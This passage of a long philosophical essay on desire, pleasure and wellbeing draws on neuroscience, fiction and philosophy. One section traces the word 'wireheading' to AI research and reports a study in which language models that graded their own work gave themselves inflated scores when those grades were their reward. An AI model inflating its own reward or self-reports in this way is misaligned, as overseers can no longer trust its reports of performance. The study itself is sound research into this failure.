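Luke Muehlhauser, who writes about AI and rationality, used this research in 2011 to argue against the claim that people act only for pleasure. He also wanted to show that programming a superintelligent machine to maximise pleasure would not be enough to make it safe. He begins with a variation on the experience machine, in which scientists offer to give you the greatest possible pleasure for an abnormally long life, then launch you into deep space at nearly the speed of light so that nobody can ever interfere. Most people refuse and start to notice that they also want to travel or to help the people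 they love.

Muehlhauser admits that people can be wrong about what they want, so he turns to neuroscience for support. If separate brain processes produce wanting and liking, and each can change without the other, then pleasure can't be the only thing that drives us. He also cites an experiment with rats that had never been short of salt and so had never enjoyed very salty water. The first time they ran short, their brains immediately showed signs of wanting it, so the wanting can't have come from the memory of an earlier pleasure.

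This is strong evidence against the view that people always do whatever they expect to enjoy most, but much weaker evidence against hedonism as a theory of wellbeing. Hedonists accept that people crave things that do them no good. They can say that evolution gave us wanting as a rough guide to pleasure because it usually works, and that an electrode makes it go wrong. The salt-starved rats did enjoy the salt, so their wanting was a good guide even without experience. A man may want a second helping and find that he doesn't enjoy it, but it is much less clear what it would mean for him to enjoy it by mistake.

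The wanting that Berridge studies is also unlikely to be the basis for anything better than pleasure. When people tell Muehlhauser that they want to help the people they love, they mean that they care about those people, which is different from having an urge to press a button. The refusals in Muehlhauser's first step are better evidence that people value something other than pleasure, but status quo bias might explain them, as it might explain the refusals Nozick expected.

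A hedonist can also say that Heath and the other doctors stimulated the wrong places. Berridge's laboratory has found small areas in rats' brains where opioid drugs increase lip-licking at sugar, one of them only about a cubic millimetre in size. An engineer could target areas like these and try to avoid affecting wanting. In theory, the user would enjoy the current a great deal and still get up when she was hungry. That would be much closer to what David Pearce has in mind than to Niven's droud.

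A device that gives pleasure without directly increasing wanting may be very hard to build. Researchers have recorded single neurons in one of the brain's pleasure areas that carry signals for liking, wanting and learning, and a current strong enough to affect one signal would probably affect the others. The user would also remember how good the stimulation felt. Even if the device never directly increased her wanting, she might come to prefer it to everything else, as Greg Stock predicted scientists would come to prefer his pill.

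If the engineer succeeded anyway, Jennison would have felt as good as his friends assumed, and a hedonist would mainly regret that he died so soon. With a feeding tube, he could have had another fifty years in the armchair. Anyone still appalled by this would have to object to his spending fifty years doing nothing but enjoying himself, because Berridge's experiments don't support an objection if the pleasure is real.

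### How the word reached AI

AI researchers now use "wireheading" for a system that tampers with the measure of its success instead of doing its task. Niven usually gets the credit for the word "wirehead", although the opening of *Death by Ecstasy* uses "current addict". In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trace "wireheading" to the rat experiments. They trained two small language models to classify film reviews, do simple sums and summarise news stories, and had the models grade their own answers. In one version, the grade was also the reward, the number that training increases, so a model could get a higher reward by always giving itself full marks than by grading imperfect work accurately. On the summaries, one model's reward rose to about 0.95 out of 1 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Its accuracy was about 0.20 when an outside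 measure set the reward. Control over the reward explains only part of the inflation, because self-grades for summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they set the reward and still by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it. The second model overrated itself but kept getting about three-quarters of its sums right, so wireheading didn't always replace the task as it replaced everything else in Jennison's life. Africa and Ting deliberately gave the models control of their own reward, and larger models may behave differently. The experiment also doesn't show that the models wanted or liked anything.

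## Reasons to Be Cheerful: choosing one's desires, and pills that replace them

A wirehead's current feels the same whatever he does. In Greg Egan's short story *Reasons To Be Cheerful* (1997), a man called Mark gets a subtler device, which lets him decide what will please him. He can turn his enjoyment of Beethoven or his interest in a stranger up or down. Nobody else controls the settings, and he can still hold down a job. But he has to choose what to like with very few existing likes to guide him.

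### The tumour, the cure and the 4,000 donors

At twelve, Mark starts to feel happy nearly all the time because he has a brain tumour that produces Leu-enkephalin, a natural opioid that in the story is the brain's main signal of happiness. His parents break down when they tell him, and he comforts them. He can think clearly about the fact that he may die, but he can't feel bad about it. His parents borrow $60,000 for a new treatment with somewhat better odds than the usual one. He later wonders whether they would have borrowed as much for a son who was sullen or terrified.

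Doctors infect the tumour cells with a virus, then cure the cancer by giving Mark a drug that kills every infected cell. But the virus seems to have picked up the tumour's gene for Leu-enkephalin, which let it infect the healthy neurons that respond to that chemical, and the drug killed those too. For the next eighteen years Mark enjoys nothing. Getting out of bed can take him three hours, and he keeps having to resist false explanations for his misery, such as the idea that everyone on a plane despises him. He thinks even a wretched future would be a triumph if he knew he was always wretched for a reason.

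An engineer named Durrani then fills the dead parts of Mark's brain with a foam that works as a network of artificial neurons. She bases its wiring on the brains of 4,000 dead men. Where one donor's neuron A connected to B and another's connected to C, Mark's neuron A connects to both. She expects his surviving memories to prune the network until it is his own.

The pruning doesn't happen. A bread roll makes him cry, and everyone at his bedside looks like an angel. After ten days he notices that he hasn't scored any piece of music below 18 out of 20. He can still feel fear and sorrow, and pictures of starving people upset him as much as anyone, so the usual complaint that engineered happiness blinds people to what is wrong doesn't apply. But he has no tastes of his own, and this bothers him. He asks Durrani to switch the network off, and she offers him the controls instead, which he works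 by picturing sliders moving. He brings Beethoven down from about 19 to 10, and the music is still pleasant but no longer moves him.

### Choosing what to like

A hedonist would have little advice for Mark beyond leaving all the sliders near the top, where they were when he asked Durrani to switch the network off. The only reason to turn one down would be that leaving it high led to less pleasure later. Several of Mark's choices follow this reasoning. He makes himself crave nothing less healthy than fruit, because he doesn't want to die of a heart attack at 55. When he takes up running, he keeps the joy of it low enough to notice if he hurts himself.

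Other choices come from the boy he used to be. Mark listens to his old music files, and he remembers that he used to run everywhere. He also keeps two of the boy's rules, not to deceive himself and not to hurt anyone. But a twelve-year-old has no opinion on many things a man of thirty must decide. The donors included straight and gay men, and the network gives Mark both kinds of desire with equal force. He would like to be monogamous and thinks it would be simpler to remove one, but the idea of removing either horrifies him, and he can't tell whether the horror is his own or comes from the prosthesis. He knows which choice would make his life easier, but he isn't sure the life would be his own if he chose whichever donors made it easiest.

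He could also turn up his satisfaction with being alone and stop wanting anyone, but he decides to fall in love. Because the donors loved such different people, everybody attracts him equally, so he turns his interest in people down to 3 or 4 for a week. Then a customer named Julia walks into the bookshop where he works, and he slowly turns it up while she browses. Each increase makes him want to turn it up further, so he has set a limit beforehand. He knows nothing about her except that she came in just after opening time.

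*Autonomy, Value, and Conditioned Desire* describes a more ordinary case. Hansel is too easily distracted at work and wishes he wanted to concentrate, so he conditions himself until he does want to. Most people would probably call his new desire authentic, because he chose it for reasons he already had. Mark also wanted to want something, and in that sense he doesn't choose from nothing. But Hansel knew exactly which desire he wanted, whereas Mark wanted to love somebody and let chance decide whom.

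Julia takes the news well at first. She says they chose each other and that it could have gone differently for both of them. The next day she leaves a message ending the relationship, because she can't be with 4,000 dead men. Mark could make himself happy about this in seconds, but he leaves the sliders alone and cries on the floor while his dinner burns. If he had removed the grief, it would have been hard to believe that he ever loved her.

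### Frankfurt's account of free will

Mark's sliders give him an unusual amount of what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called freedom of the will. In a 1971 paper, Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. Someone may want both to exercise and to lie on the sofa, and want to act on the desire to exercise. For Frankfurt, a person's will is the desire that moves them to act, and it is free if they are free to have the will they want. An addict who takes a drug while wishing he wouldn't act on his craving lacks this freedom. The woman with the thalamic electrode lacked it too when she begged her family to keep the stimulator from her.

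On Frankfurt's account, whether a person acts freely depends only on how her desires fit together when she acts, not on how she came to have them. Taylor Cyr (2018), in *Carving a Life from Legacy*, sets out the standard objection with a case adapted from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Beth was petty and rather cruel at school, and worked for years to become the very kind person she is now. Chuck tortures animals and has trained himself out of feeling guilty about it. One night, psychologists erase Beth's values and replace them with Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she fully endorses it and wants to act on it, and she kills him. She meets Frankfurt's conditions, yet many people would say that she didn't act freely. If they are right, freedom depends partly on a person's history.

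Cyr finds an answer in the last scene of Egan's story. Mark's father comes to visit, and Mark reflects that his parents and millions of ancestors are already in his head, so perhaps 4,000 more people make little difference. Nobody chooses the character they start life with, so a person's first free act, if there is one, must come from a character they had no control over. Lacking that control therefore can't rule out freedom for Mark or Beth. Cyr still thinks Beth is less free than someone who has had years to shape her own character. Freedom comes in degrees, much as a beginner at tennis has some control over where her serve lands and an expert has more.

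Mark knows where his tastes came from, while Beth doesn't. Cyr doesn't make this knowledge a condition of freedom, because few of us could trace our own tastes accurately and Cyr doesn't want to conclude that we are unfree. A more drastic response is that nobody is free, since nobody is the ultimate author of her own character. Cyr replies that this standard is impossible to meet. A woman would have to control what made her who she is, and before that what made her able to do so, and so on back before she was born.

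This argument works well against anyone who thinks that free people must have made themselves. It is less convincing about Beth, because a baby's first character doesn't overwrite anything, while Beth's new values replaced a character she had worked on for years. The appeal to degrees of freedom also weakens the conclusion. A toddler may be free enough to be told off for pulling the cat's tail, but nobody would try her for murder. If Beth is only about that free on her first morning with Chuck's values, people who refuse to blame her for George's death don't have much to disagree with. Mark is more like the baby than like Beth, since the cancer treatment had left him almost no tastes to overwrite, and he agreed to the operation.

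Even if Beth is free, she may still be worse off. Suppose the psychologists had erased her love for her husband and given her a harmless passion for stamps. She would endorse the passion and could indulge it every day. Frankfurt's account doesn't cover wellbeing, so we can't use it to decide whether the change would be good for her.

### Love on a drip

Parfit's addictive drug, described earlier, raises the sum of a person's satisfied desires, although that person would prefer a whole life without the addiction. Parfit admits that this preference might be weak, since the addict mainly dislikes the idea of being addicted and having to carry supplies. Giving more weight to strong desires therefore makes the sum favour the drug even more.

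The drug in George Saunders's short story *Escape from Spiderhead* (2010) is much more tempting. Jeff, who is serving a sentence for killing another teenager in a fight, tests drugs for a researcher called Abnesti. He meets a woman, Heather, and finds her about average. Then Abnesti starts a drip, and they fall passionately in love. Jeff says each desire arises at the same moment as its satisfaction, as if he longed for a taste and found the food already in his mouth. An hour or so later, another drug returns them to normal, and they get dressed and shake hands. After lunch the same thing happens with another woman, Rachel.

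Unlike Parfit's injection, this drug gives intense pleasure, so a hedonist has no objection while it lasts. Heathwood's suggestion of counting only desires for things with real appeal doesn't exclude this case either, because Heather appeals to Jeff enormously. Asking which whole life he prefers doesn't help much, because the drug changes his answer. Before lunch he would choose a life with Heather, in the afternoon he would choose one with Rachel, and by the evening he wants neither.

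The drug also makes Jeff think that he has always longed for exactly these sensations and never noticed. So he can't tell which desires are his own by asking which ones feel long-standing. He remembers everything afterwards, and he is sad that love could feel so real and then disappear because of something Abnesti did.

Abnesti makes a reasonable case for the drug. It could help people who can't love and people who are heartbroken, and he hopes it could even stop wars. But he first has to prove that no trace of love remains. He gives Heather a drug that causes unbearable despair and has Jeff describe his feelings as he watches her. Heather dies, and Abnesti's assistant, listening for signs of romantic love, hears only "basic human feeling". When Abnesti wants to repeat the test on Rachel, Jeff refuses, although he no longer cares for her in particular and has just read that she murdered three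 people.

Jeff's refusal has some effect because the rules require him to say "Acknowledge" before each drug. Abnesti has already got him to say it once by threatening to take away Jeff's weekly call to his mother. This time Abnesti goes to get permission to use an obedience drug without Jeff's consent. While he is out, Jeff takes the despair drug himself and dies, so that nobody will be there to describe Rachel's suffering and the staff will have no reason to cause it. The love drug had twice given Jeff a new strongest desire in a single day without affecting his unwillingness to hurt people, which the obedience drug would have overcome.

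### Arneson's pill

The philosopher Richard Arneson (2006) imagined a pill that would permanently replace his desires, and that he is free to refuse. He is married to Sam, close to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. If he took the pill, he would lose all these desires and want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He would also be more satisfied over his whole life than if he had refused.

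Most readers will dislike this partly because the new life sounds poor. Michael St. Jules (2024) removes that distraction in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* by changing what the pill does. Arneson would want only to learn about the world, and would live modestly and spend his days happily reading science. Unlike someone in Nozick's tank, he would have accurate beliefs about his life. He would be very happy without the pill but happier with it, by any general measure of how a person feels about his own life. St. Jules includes preferences about one's life as a whole among these measures, so Parfit's way of rejecting the injection does not work against this pill. If his family would suffer from losing him, we can suppose that they take similar pills.

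On any theory that judges a life by its total satisfaction, Arneson should take the pill. John Rawls complained in 1982 that such theories turn us into "bare persons", who are ready to abandon any conviction, attachment or loyalty if a different one promises more satisfaction. If Sam's husband were a bare person, he would stop being devoted to Sam as soon as somebody else offered him slightly more satisfaction. People do leave marriages and change careers, and sometimes they are right to. But a bare person is strange because his attachments give him no reason to refuse the swap except the satisfaction they bring him.

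St. Jules doesn't object to Arneson taking the pill if he really does care more about his own satisfaction than about Sam and philosophy. But if Arneson cares more about them, St. Jules thinks the pill would be worse for him, however much satisfaction it brought, because it is worse by the standards of the attitudes he has and would otherwise have kept. He appeals to the Platinum Rule, which tells us to treat other people as they would have us treat them. If we force the pill on Arneson, he will be glad later, but we will have acted against his wishes at the time. If we leave him alone, we treat him as he wishes throughout, and nobody's wishes go unmet, because the man who would have been grateful for the pill never exists.

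*Change Your Desires to Fit the World or Change the World to Fit Your Desires?* discusses a similar case from the philosopher Dale Dorsey. Faith, an air force pilot, has long wanted to be an astronaut and would pass the last tests. She could instead take a pill that makes her content to stay a pilot. Either way, she spends her future wanting to do what she is doing, so if we score the two lives by how well her desires at the time are met, she has as much reason to take the pill as to go into space. If we instead judge both futures by what she wants now, with full knowledge of how each would turn out, she has more reason to become an astronaut, but the answer then depends heavily on whatever she happens to want on the day she decides.

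### Is he wrong about his own good?

People often misjudge what is good for them, as when a teenager won't wear sunscreen because he can't imagine being fifty, so Arneson's refusal might be a mistake too. St. Jules agrees that people can be badly informed, discount how they will feel later, or ignore some of their own emotions. In these cases, he says, they give the wrong weight to attitudes that they have or will have. The teenager will be fifty one day whether or not he wears sunscreen, and he will mind having skin cancer. But Arneson will want to read science all day only if he takes the pill, so if he refuses, he isn't neglecting any attitude that he will ever have.

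This is a good answer about the pill, but it also seems to apply to cases where it shouldn't. A woman who has never skied and refuses to try may be missing something she would love. But if she stays at home, she will never have the love of skiing that she failed to consider. *Some implications of radical empathy*, another of St. Jules's essays, deals with this by counting dispositions. If she is disposed to enjoy skiing, in a sense she already has a preference for it without knowing it. Arneson has no such disposition towards a life of nothing but reading until the pill gives him one.

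Another way to resist the argument is to accept that the pill would make Arneson better off but say it would be wrong to force it on him. St. Jules finds this puzzling because, if the pill is better for Arneson, the rule against manipulation stops us from doing him a favour, and it isn't clear what the rule is for. A rule that only forbids me to manipulate Arneson also gives me no reason to stop anyone else from doing it. But most people aren't puzzled when a surgeon believes an operation would be best for a patient and still accepts her refusal because it is her body. They would probably also expect a nurse to stop a colleague who operated on her anyway. St. Jules himself accepts practical reasons for respecting consent, since ignoring it tends to turn out badly and destroys trust.

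A more serious limitation of the rule against manipulation is that it doesn't help Arneson and Faith decide what to do, since both are free to refuse and nobody is manipulating them. Arneson still has to decide whether the pill would be good for him, and anyone who thinks taking it would be a mistake needs more than a rule about consent.

Arneson's own answer was that the two lives may be too different to compare. If a friend swallowed such a pill by accident, he wrote, we should on balance be neither glad nor sad for the friend's sake. This avoids saying that the friend would be better off, but St. Jules points out that it also leaves us with no reason, for the friend's own sake, to knock the pill out of his hand. Most people would intervene, but many would be thinking of the friend's children, which makes their reaction weaker evidence about the friend's own good. If the friend had no family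 and had often said that he would hate to lose his love of philosophy, I suspect most people would still try to stop him. Refusing in general to compare different sets of attitudes would also make it hard to say that one person is better off than another, which we need to do whenever we decide whom to help first.

### Satisfying preferences without creating them

St. Jules concludes that we should adopt a preference-affecting view, on which it is good to satisfy preferences but neither good nor bad in itself to create satisfied ones. He models it on a view about population that the philosopher Jan Narveson summed up in 1973 as "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". On St. Jules's view, the fact that a new desire would be satisfied is no reason to give it to someone, just as on Narveson's view the fact that a new person would be happy is no reason to create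 her.

To illustrate Arneson's choice with invented numbers, suppose his present attachments are worth 80 if he honours them and −80 if he doesn't, and the desires the pill would give him are worth 200.

| Rule | Without the pill | With the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Add up all the desires he ever has | 80 | 120 |
| Count only the desires he has before the choice | 80 | −80 |

By the second rule, he should refuse even if the new desires are worth a million. The rule also assigns no value to the ninety implanted desires in the earlier example, or to Parfit's morning injections. One compromise is to add the two rows together, so that the new desires would have to be worth more than 320, instead of 160, to justify the pill. St. Jules considers a compromise of this kind and rejects it, because enough new satisfaction could still outweigh what Arneson cares about.

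His own version is more complicated than the second row because he gives later attitudes some weight. *Radical empathy*, his overview of the series, favours an actualist view, which counts the attitudes people actually end up with. If Arneson refuses the pill, he has only his old attachments, and given those he approves of refusing. If he takes it, his new desires are actual too, and he may then approve of the pill strongly enough to outweigh his old attachments. Either choice could therefore turn out to be right once he has made it. The theory needs a further rule about which attitudes count while he is still deciding if it is to imply that he should refuse.

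St. Jules also suggests in *Radical empathy* that when a chemical makes someone feel good or bad about nothing in particular, the feeling may have no importance of its own. Mark's happiness at twelve might be an example, since he would have felt it whatever happened to him. This is harder to accept about his despair over the next eighteen years, which wasn't about anything either but was plainly terrible for him. On this view, the despair can still be bad because he hated feeling that way and wanted it to stop. The same reasoning can justify Durrani's operation, because Mark already wanted a job, a family and ordinary love, even though he couldn't imagine what having them would be like.

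If creating happy people isn't good in itself, the happy lives that human extinction would prevent are no reason to avoid it, though the deaths of people alive now still would be. St. Jules accepts that his view makes preventing extinction a lower priority than it is for most utilitarians. Some readers will take this as a reason to reject the view, while others may be relieved because they already doubt that we owe anything to people who will never exist.

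Education raises a more familiar problem. Suppose a girl of seven wants to play football, but her parents make her take violin lessons instead. At twenty she loves the violin and has forgotten about football. If we count all the desires she ever has, the lessons may have been very good for her. But if creating satisfied desires is neutral, her love of the violin doesn't count in favour of the lessons, while her unmet desire to play football counts against them. Most of growing up is like this, because children lose nearly all their early ambitions and acquire new ones that other people have encouraged.

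The view can be defended in several ways. The girl would have outgrown many of the wishes she had at seven without any lessons, so her parents couldn't have preserved them by leaving her alone. She will want some things however they raise her, such as friends and enough money, and reading and arithmetic will help with those. People who change their own tastes by practice usually want to change them, as St. Jules says in reply to a commenter, so an adult who takes up the cello to learn to love it is serving a preference she already has. A seven-year-old rarely has such a preference, but she may already have a disposition to enjoy the violin, and then the lessons serve that disposition.

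That last defence matters most, and it isn't obvious that it succeeds. Teaching often creates the disposition as well as the enjoyment. If we say that the girl was disposed to love the violin *given the right teacher*, somebody can say that Arneson was disposed to love a life of reading given the right pill. One difference is that lessons can fail, whereas the pill always works. Plenty of children have six years of lessons and never play again, so a young woman who still plays at twenty has had a real chance to decide against it. This shows that lessons leave her more freedom than the pill would, but not that coming to love the violin made her life better.

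Many parents believe that it did, and an objective-list theorist can agree with them. On a strict preference-affecting view it didn't, unless the music served some preference or disposition the girl had anyway. Because of the same neutrality, the World State gets no credit on this view for Deltas who like their work.

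## Life without desire: Houellebecq's neo-humans, Plato and the case for agency

Arneson's pill would have replaced one set of desires with another. In Michel Houellebecq's novel *The Possibility of an Island* (2005), geneticists remove most desires and put nothing in their place. Most of the novel is the life story of Daniel1, a rich and unhappy French comedian of our time. He becomes involved with a sect that promises immortality through cloning, and he kills himself after his affair with Esther, a woman half his age, ends. Two of his clones, Daniel24 and Daniel25, narrate the rest about two thousand years later.

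The clones call themselves neo-humans. Each lives alone in a fenced compound and talks to the others only over a network. Their modified bodies live on sunlight, water and mineral salts, so they don't have to farm, cook or earn a living. When one dies, a new clone takes his place and continues his main work of reading the ancestor's life story and writing a commentary on it. *The Possibility of an Island by Michel Houellebecq*, a PopMatters review, describes their world as calm and humourless because its designers removed the passions that had caused so much suffering.

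The neo-humans follow a prophet, the Supreme Sister, who teaches that they are only a stage on the way to better beings, the Future Ones. They are supposed to study their ancestors' longings until they understand them with detachment. According to MostlyFiction's review, *The Possibility of an Island by Michel Houellebecq*, this study often has the opposite effect. Near the end of their lives, many neo-humans start writing verse and feeling "a desire for desire". Some leave to join the savages, the remaining humans who scrounge around the fences.

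Marie23, whom Daniel25 knows only from her messages, leaves first. He follows with his dog, Fox. He had expected his years of safe, painless routine to make him happy, but he feels only torpor. Savages kill Fox, and Daniel25 walks on across a dried-up plain to what is left of the sea. He isn't happy there either. He decides not to go back, and expects to live about sixty more years with every day much the same.

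The neo-humans still have a desire for desire, a meta-preference that has outlasted most of the desires it is about. Perhaps the geneticists did a poor job, and better ones would have removed this longing too. Or perhaps nobody can spend a lifetime reading about love and jealousy without wondering what they are like. The novel doesn't settle this. It is also a weak case against freedom from desire, because Daniel25 has never touched another neo-human and may have needed company more than passions.

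### Stones, corpses and leaking jars

Long before genetics, philosophers argued about whether wanting nothing could make anyone happy. In Plato's *Gorgias*, written around 380 BC, Socrates talks to Callicles, an ambitious young Athenian. Callicles thinks the best life is to let one's appetites grow as large as possible and to have the courage and intelligence to satisfy them. Socrates asks whether people are wrong to call those who need nothing happy. Callicles replies that if they were right, stones and corpses would be the happiest of all.

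Socrates answers by comparing two men who each own jars, which they fill with wine, honey, milk and other things that are hard to get. One man's jars are sound, and once he has filled them he needn't think about them again. The other's jars leak, so he has to keep filling them day and night, and he is in agony whenever he stops. Socrates asks which of them is happier.

Callicles isn't persuaded. He says the man with full jars has no pleasure left and lives like a stone, because pleasure consists in having as much as possible flow in. Socrates then asks about a man who itches and can scratch himself all his life. Callicles reluctantly agrees that this man would live pleasantly, and even happily. The woman with the thalamic electrode lived almost like this, and she begged for help to stop.

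Socrates and Callicles both overstate their cases. Socrates assumes that a leaking jar means agony, but most people who get hungry before lunch enjoy lunch more and hardly suffer while they wait. Callicles likens the man with full jars to a stone, but the man wanted wine, went to some trouble to get it and now has it, whereas a stone never wanted anything. They are alike only if a satisfied desire is no better than the absence of desire.

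### The defence of wanting less

Epicurus, who founded a school in Athens about eighty years later, agreed with Callicles that pleasure is the good. But he thought that pleasure reaches its limit once pain and want are gone, after which it can vary but not increase. The best state is therefore ataraxia, or freedom from disturbance, and people reach it by dropping the desires that have no natural limit, such as those for fame and great wealth. Desires for food, shelter and safety can stay because they are easy to satisfy. In his *Letter to Menoeceus*, he writes that bread and water give the greatest pleasure to someone who is hungry.

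A rival school, the Cyrenaics, said this painless state was the condition of a corpse, which is also Callicles' objection. That objection doesn't fit the way Epicurus lived. He wrote dozens of books, shared a house and garden with his friends, and once asked one of them to send a pot of cheese so he could have a feast. He gave up the desires that would have made him depend on luck or powerful people, and kept enough of the others to fill his days.

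Buddhists instead distinguish between two kinds of desire. They hold that craving, in Pali *taṇhā* (literally "thirst"), is the cause of suffering, but that *chanda*, the intention or wish to do something, can be wholesome. In one of the early discourses, the monk Ananda tells a brahmin named Unnabha that the Buddha's training is for giving up desire, and that one does this partly by means of desire. Unnabha objects that such a path could never end. Ananda asks him whether he had wanted to come to the park that day, and whether the wish subsided once he arrived. Unnabha says that it did. Craving doesn't subside in this way because, like a leaking jar, it can't be filled.

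On this view, ending craving leaves the will intact. The Buddha of the discourses has no craving left after his awakening, but he teaches for forty-five years, founds an order of monks and changes its rules when they work badly. During one visit his back aches, so he asks Ananda to take over the talk and lies down. On Stalnaker's account of desire as a disposition to act, he still has many desires, so "life without desire" is a misleading name for the Buddhist goal. How many people reach that goal is uncertain, because the evidence comes mostly from texts by admirers.

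Fehige claims that a satisfied desire is worth nothing, which neither Epicurus nor the Buddhists need to say. He supports the claim with an example, quoted in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* (Dietz, 2023), in which we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. Her wish comes true at once, but it is hard to believe that we have done her a favour.

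Dietz adds a complication with another example, in which someone hypnotises a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. The hypnosis doesn't seem to benefit her, but giving her the book once she wants it does. These judgments look inconsistent, because they imply that a new satisfied desire both is and isn't good for her. Fehige's view accommodates both. The philosopher Peter Singer compares an unsatisfied preference to a debit in a ledger. The hypnosis creates a debit and the gift cancels it, so the woman ends up where she started.

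The view has an unwelcome consequence, which Fehige accepts. As Dietz points out, it implies that a life in which every desire comes true is no better for the person than never having been born. If each unmet desire subtracts a point and satisfied desires add nothing, a woman who satisfies ten thousand desires and fails in one scores −1, while someone who never existed scores 0. The view also implies that taking up any new ambition for its own sake is a mistake, since even one with a 90% chance of success has an expected score of −0.1.

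Kate's case may also show less than Fehige needs. Nothing in it suggests that she enjoys the tree, or ever sees it. Heathwood, whom Dietz cites on the other side, thinks it plausible that we benefit a friend by introducing her to a hobby or dish she will come to love. If Kate saw the tree every morning and it delighted her, more people would probably say the pill had done her some good. Her example would then show only that satisfying a desire is worth little when nobody enjoys it.

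### Patients who start nothing

Some people lose most of their wants through brain damage. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described one such man in *Obsessional-type compulsive behavior caused by bilateral circumscribed pallidostriatal necrosis* (1981). He had been healthy until 1968, when a wasp sting led to damage in his basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help turn motives into actions. They reported that he had a mental vacuum without anxiety, although his intellect was almost normal. He also had compulsions, as some later patients did. *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia* (Laplane, Baulac and colleagues, 1984) added three patients whose inertia lifted when somebody stimulated them. Laplane and Dubois (2001) called the condition auto-activation deficit. Others call it athymhormia, from Greek words for feeling and impulse.

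*Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* (2004) describes several cases in detail, including that of a retired police officer of 64 who became completely inactive within a few weeks. He made no plans and didn't ask for food even after more than 24 hours without any. When someone fed him, he ate dishes he had once disliked with the same apparent satisfaction as his old favourites. He said he was neither sad nor anxious.

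Before he lost interest in things, a 60-year-old university professor had been energetic, sometimes starting work at three in the morning, and had loved gardening, reading and good food. He went to a doctor about his loss of interest, but over the next seven years he never complained, seemed bored or began a conversation with his neurologist. He would sit in silence until the first question came and then answer it sensibly. When asked what he had been thinking about, he always replied that he had been thinking about nothing. His memory and general intelligence were intact, and he still did some teaching as a routine. "I do things just because I ought to," he said, "without any liking or enthusiasm."

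A young woman in Corsica had the condition after carbon monoxide poisoning. One morning her parents left her on a bench in the village square to rest, and after sunset they found her in the same place. Another time they left her under an umbrella on the beach, and she stayed where she was when the shade moved. Scientific American's *Drowning Mr. M* seems to describe the same woman, and adds that she felt the heat and suffered second-degree burns. Its main case is a man who dived into his swimming pool, took a few strokes, stopped and sank. He knew that he was drowning and that a few kicks would save him, but he couldn't bring himself to kick. When his daughter dived in after him, the sight of her got him moving and he came up on his own. Doctors later found two large tumours in his brain, one pressing on the basal ganglia.

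These patients are content only in the sense that they don't complain. A retired teacher with the condition said that her nephew's death would once have devastated her but now wasn't such a big deal, and patients seem to lose joy along with grief. Their cases challenge Epicurus's view that the greatest pleasure is freedom from pain and disturbance. The professor had no pain and little to disturb him, yet he reported no liking for anything. An Epicurean could reply that he wasn't free of disturbance, since he had to force himself out of bed. But the more natural conclusion is that peace of mind is pleasant only for someone who can still enjoy it.

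Most patients don't get much better, according to the follow-up studies cited in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*. *Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes one who did, KD. He was 41 when strokes damaged his basal ganglia on both sides. He lost his job and then didn't bother to claim unemployment benefit. After moving house, he left his music system in its boxes, although he had been an enthusiast. He knew that he had changed and that his friends found him boring, but he showed little concern.

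Adam and colleagues tested KD with a game in which a light turned from red to amber to green and he then had to look at a target. The sooner he looked after the green light, the more he won, up to £1.50, but he paid a 10p fine if he looked too early. Starting an eye movement takes about a fifth of a second, so a player who waits for green wins very little. Healthy volunteers gambled by moving early on 42% of trials and won an average of 18p a trial, while KD moved early on 8% and won 14p.

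The doctors first gave him levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. After a break they put him on ropinirole, which acts on dopamine receptors directly. On ropinirole he moved early on 45% of trials and won about 27p. Practice can't explain all of this, because his early movements dropped sharply during the four weeks he spent off medication. Outside the laboratory he became more talkative, took an interest in what was going on around him and found a job. His score on a 12-point apathy scale fell from 8 to 4, which is within the normal range. He said he was getting on better with people. Adam and colleagues don't report whether he preferred his new state overall, though he had gone back and forth between the two states and would have been a good person to ask.

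### Is agency part of a good life?

A monk and a stroke patient both seem content. The monk gave up his career at thirty-five after years of thought. He owns very little, doesn't eat after noon and wants hardly anything he doesn't have. The stroke left the patient with the professor's condition. To make his case as favourable as possible, we can suppose that he also feels quietly happy all day, although the professor didn't.

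Aristotle would say that only the monk can be living well. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that happiness is an activity, not a condition. A man might have every virtue and sleep through his whole life, and nobody would call him happy except to defend a theory at all costs. Aristotle adds that the crown at the Olympic Games goes to people who compete, not to whoever is strongest or most handsome. The patient still has his intelligence and knowledge but uses them only when someone asks him a question. The monk may look just as idle, but he trains his attention for hours a day, and Aristotle ranked contemplation above every other activity.

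The economist Amartya Sen's comparison of fasting and starving fits the two men even better. A person who fasts may eat as little as a person who starves, but only the one who fasts could have eaten and chose not to. The monk who is hungry in the evening is fasting, but the police officer who went a day without asking for food wasn't, because he had lost the ability to make use of the choice, even with food within reach.

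In *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom* (1985), Sen also separates a person's agency from her wellbeing. Her agency concerns everything she has reason to pursue, whether or not it does her any good. A woman who works for her country's independence can succeed and end up poorer, more tired and in prison. This distinction helps the case for agency, since agency can matter even if it doesn't make anyone better off. But it also weakens the claim that the patient is badly off, because he may have lost something important that wasn't part of his wellbeing.

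A hedonist will say that the imaginary patient, who has lost his initiative but feels fine, has lost nothing. The real patients' cases can't refute her, because they lost their pleasures along with their initiative. Only the imaginary case separates the two. Suppose a mother learns that her daughter is about to become like him, with a nurse always on hand and good spirits guaranteed. If she would be sorry for her daughter's sake, she probably thinks that agency is part of a good life. If she wouldn't, little in Aristotle will persuade her that it is. The argument doesn't imply that a life with very little agency is worthless. Someone with severe brain damage may still enjoy music and her family's company, and an objective-list theorist can count both as good for her.

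### Noticing trouble and doing something about it

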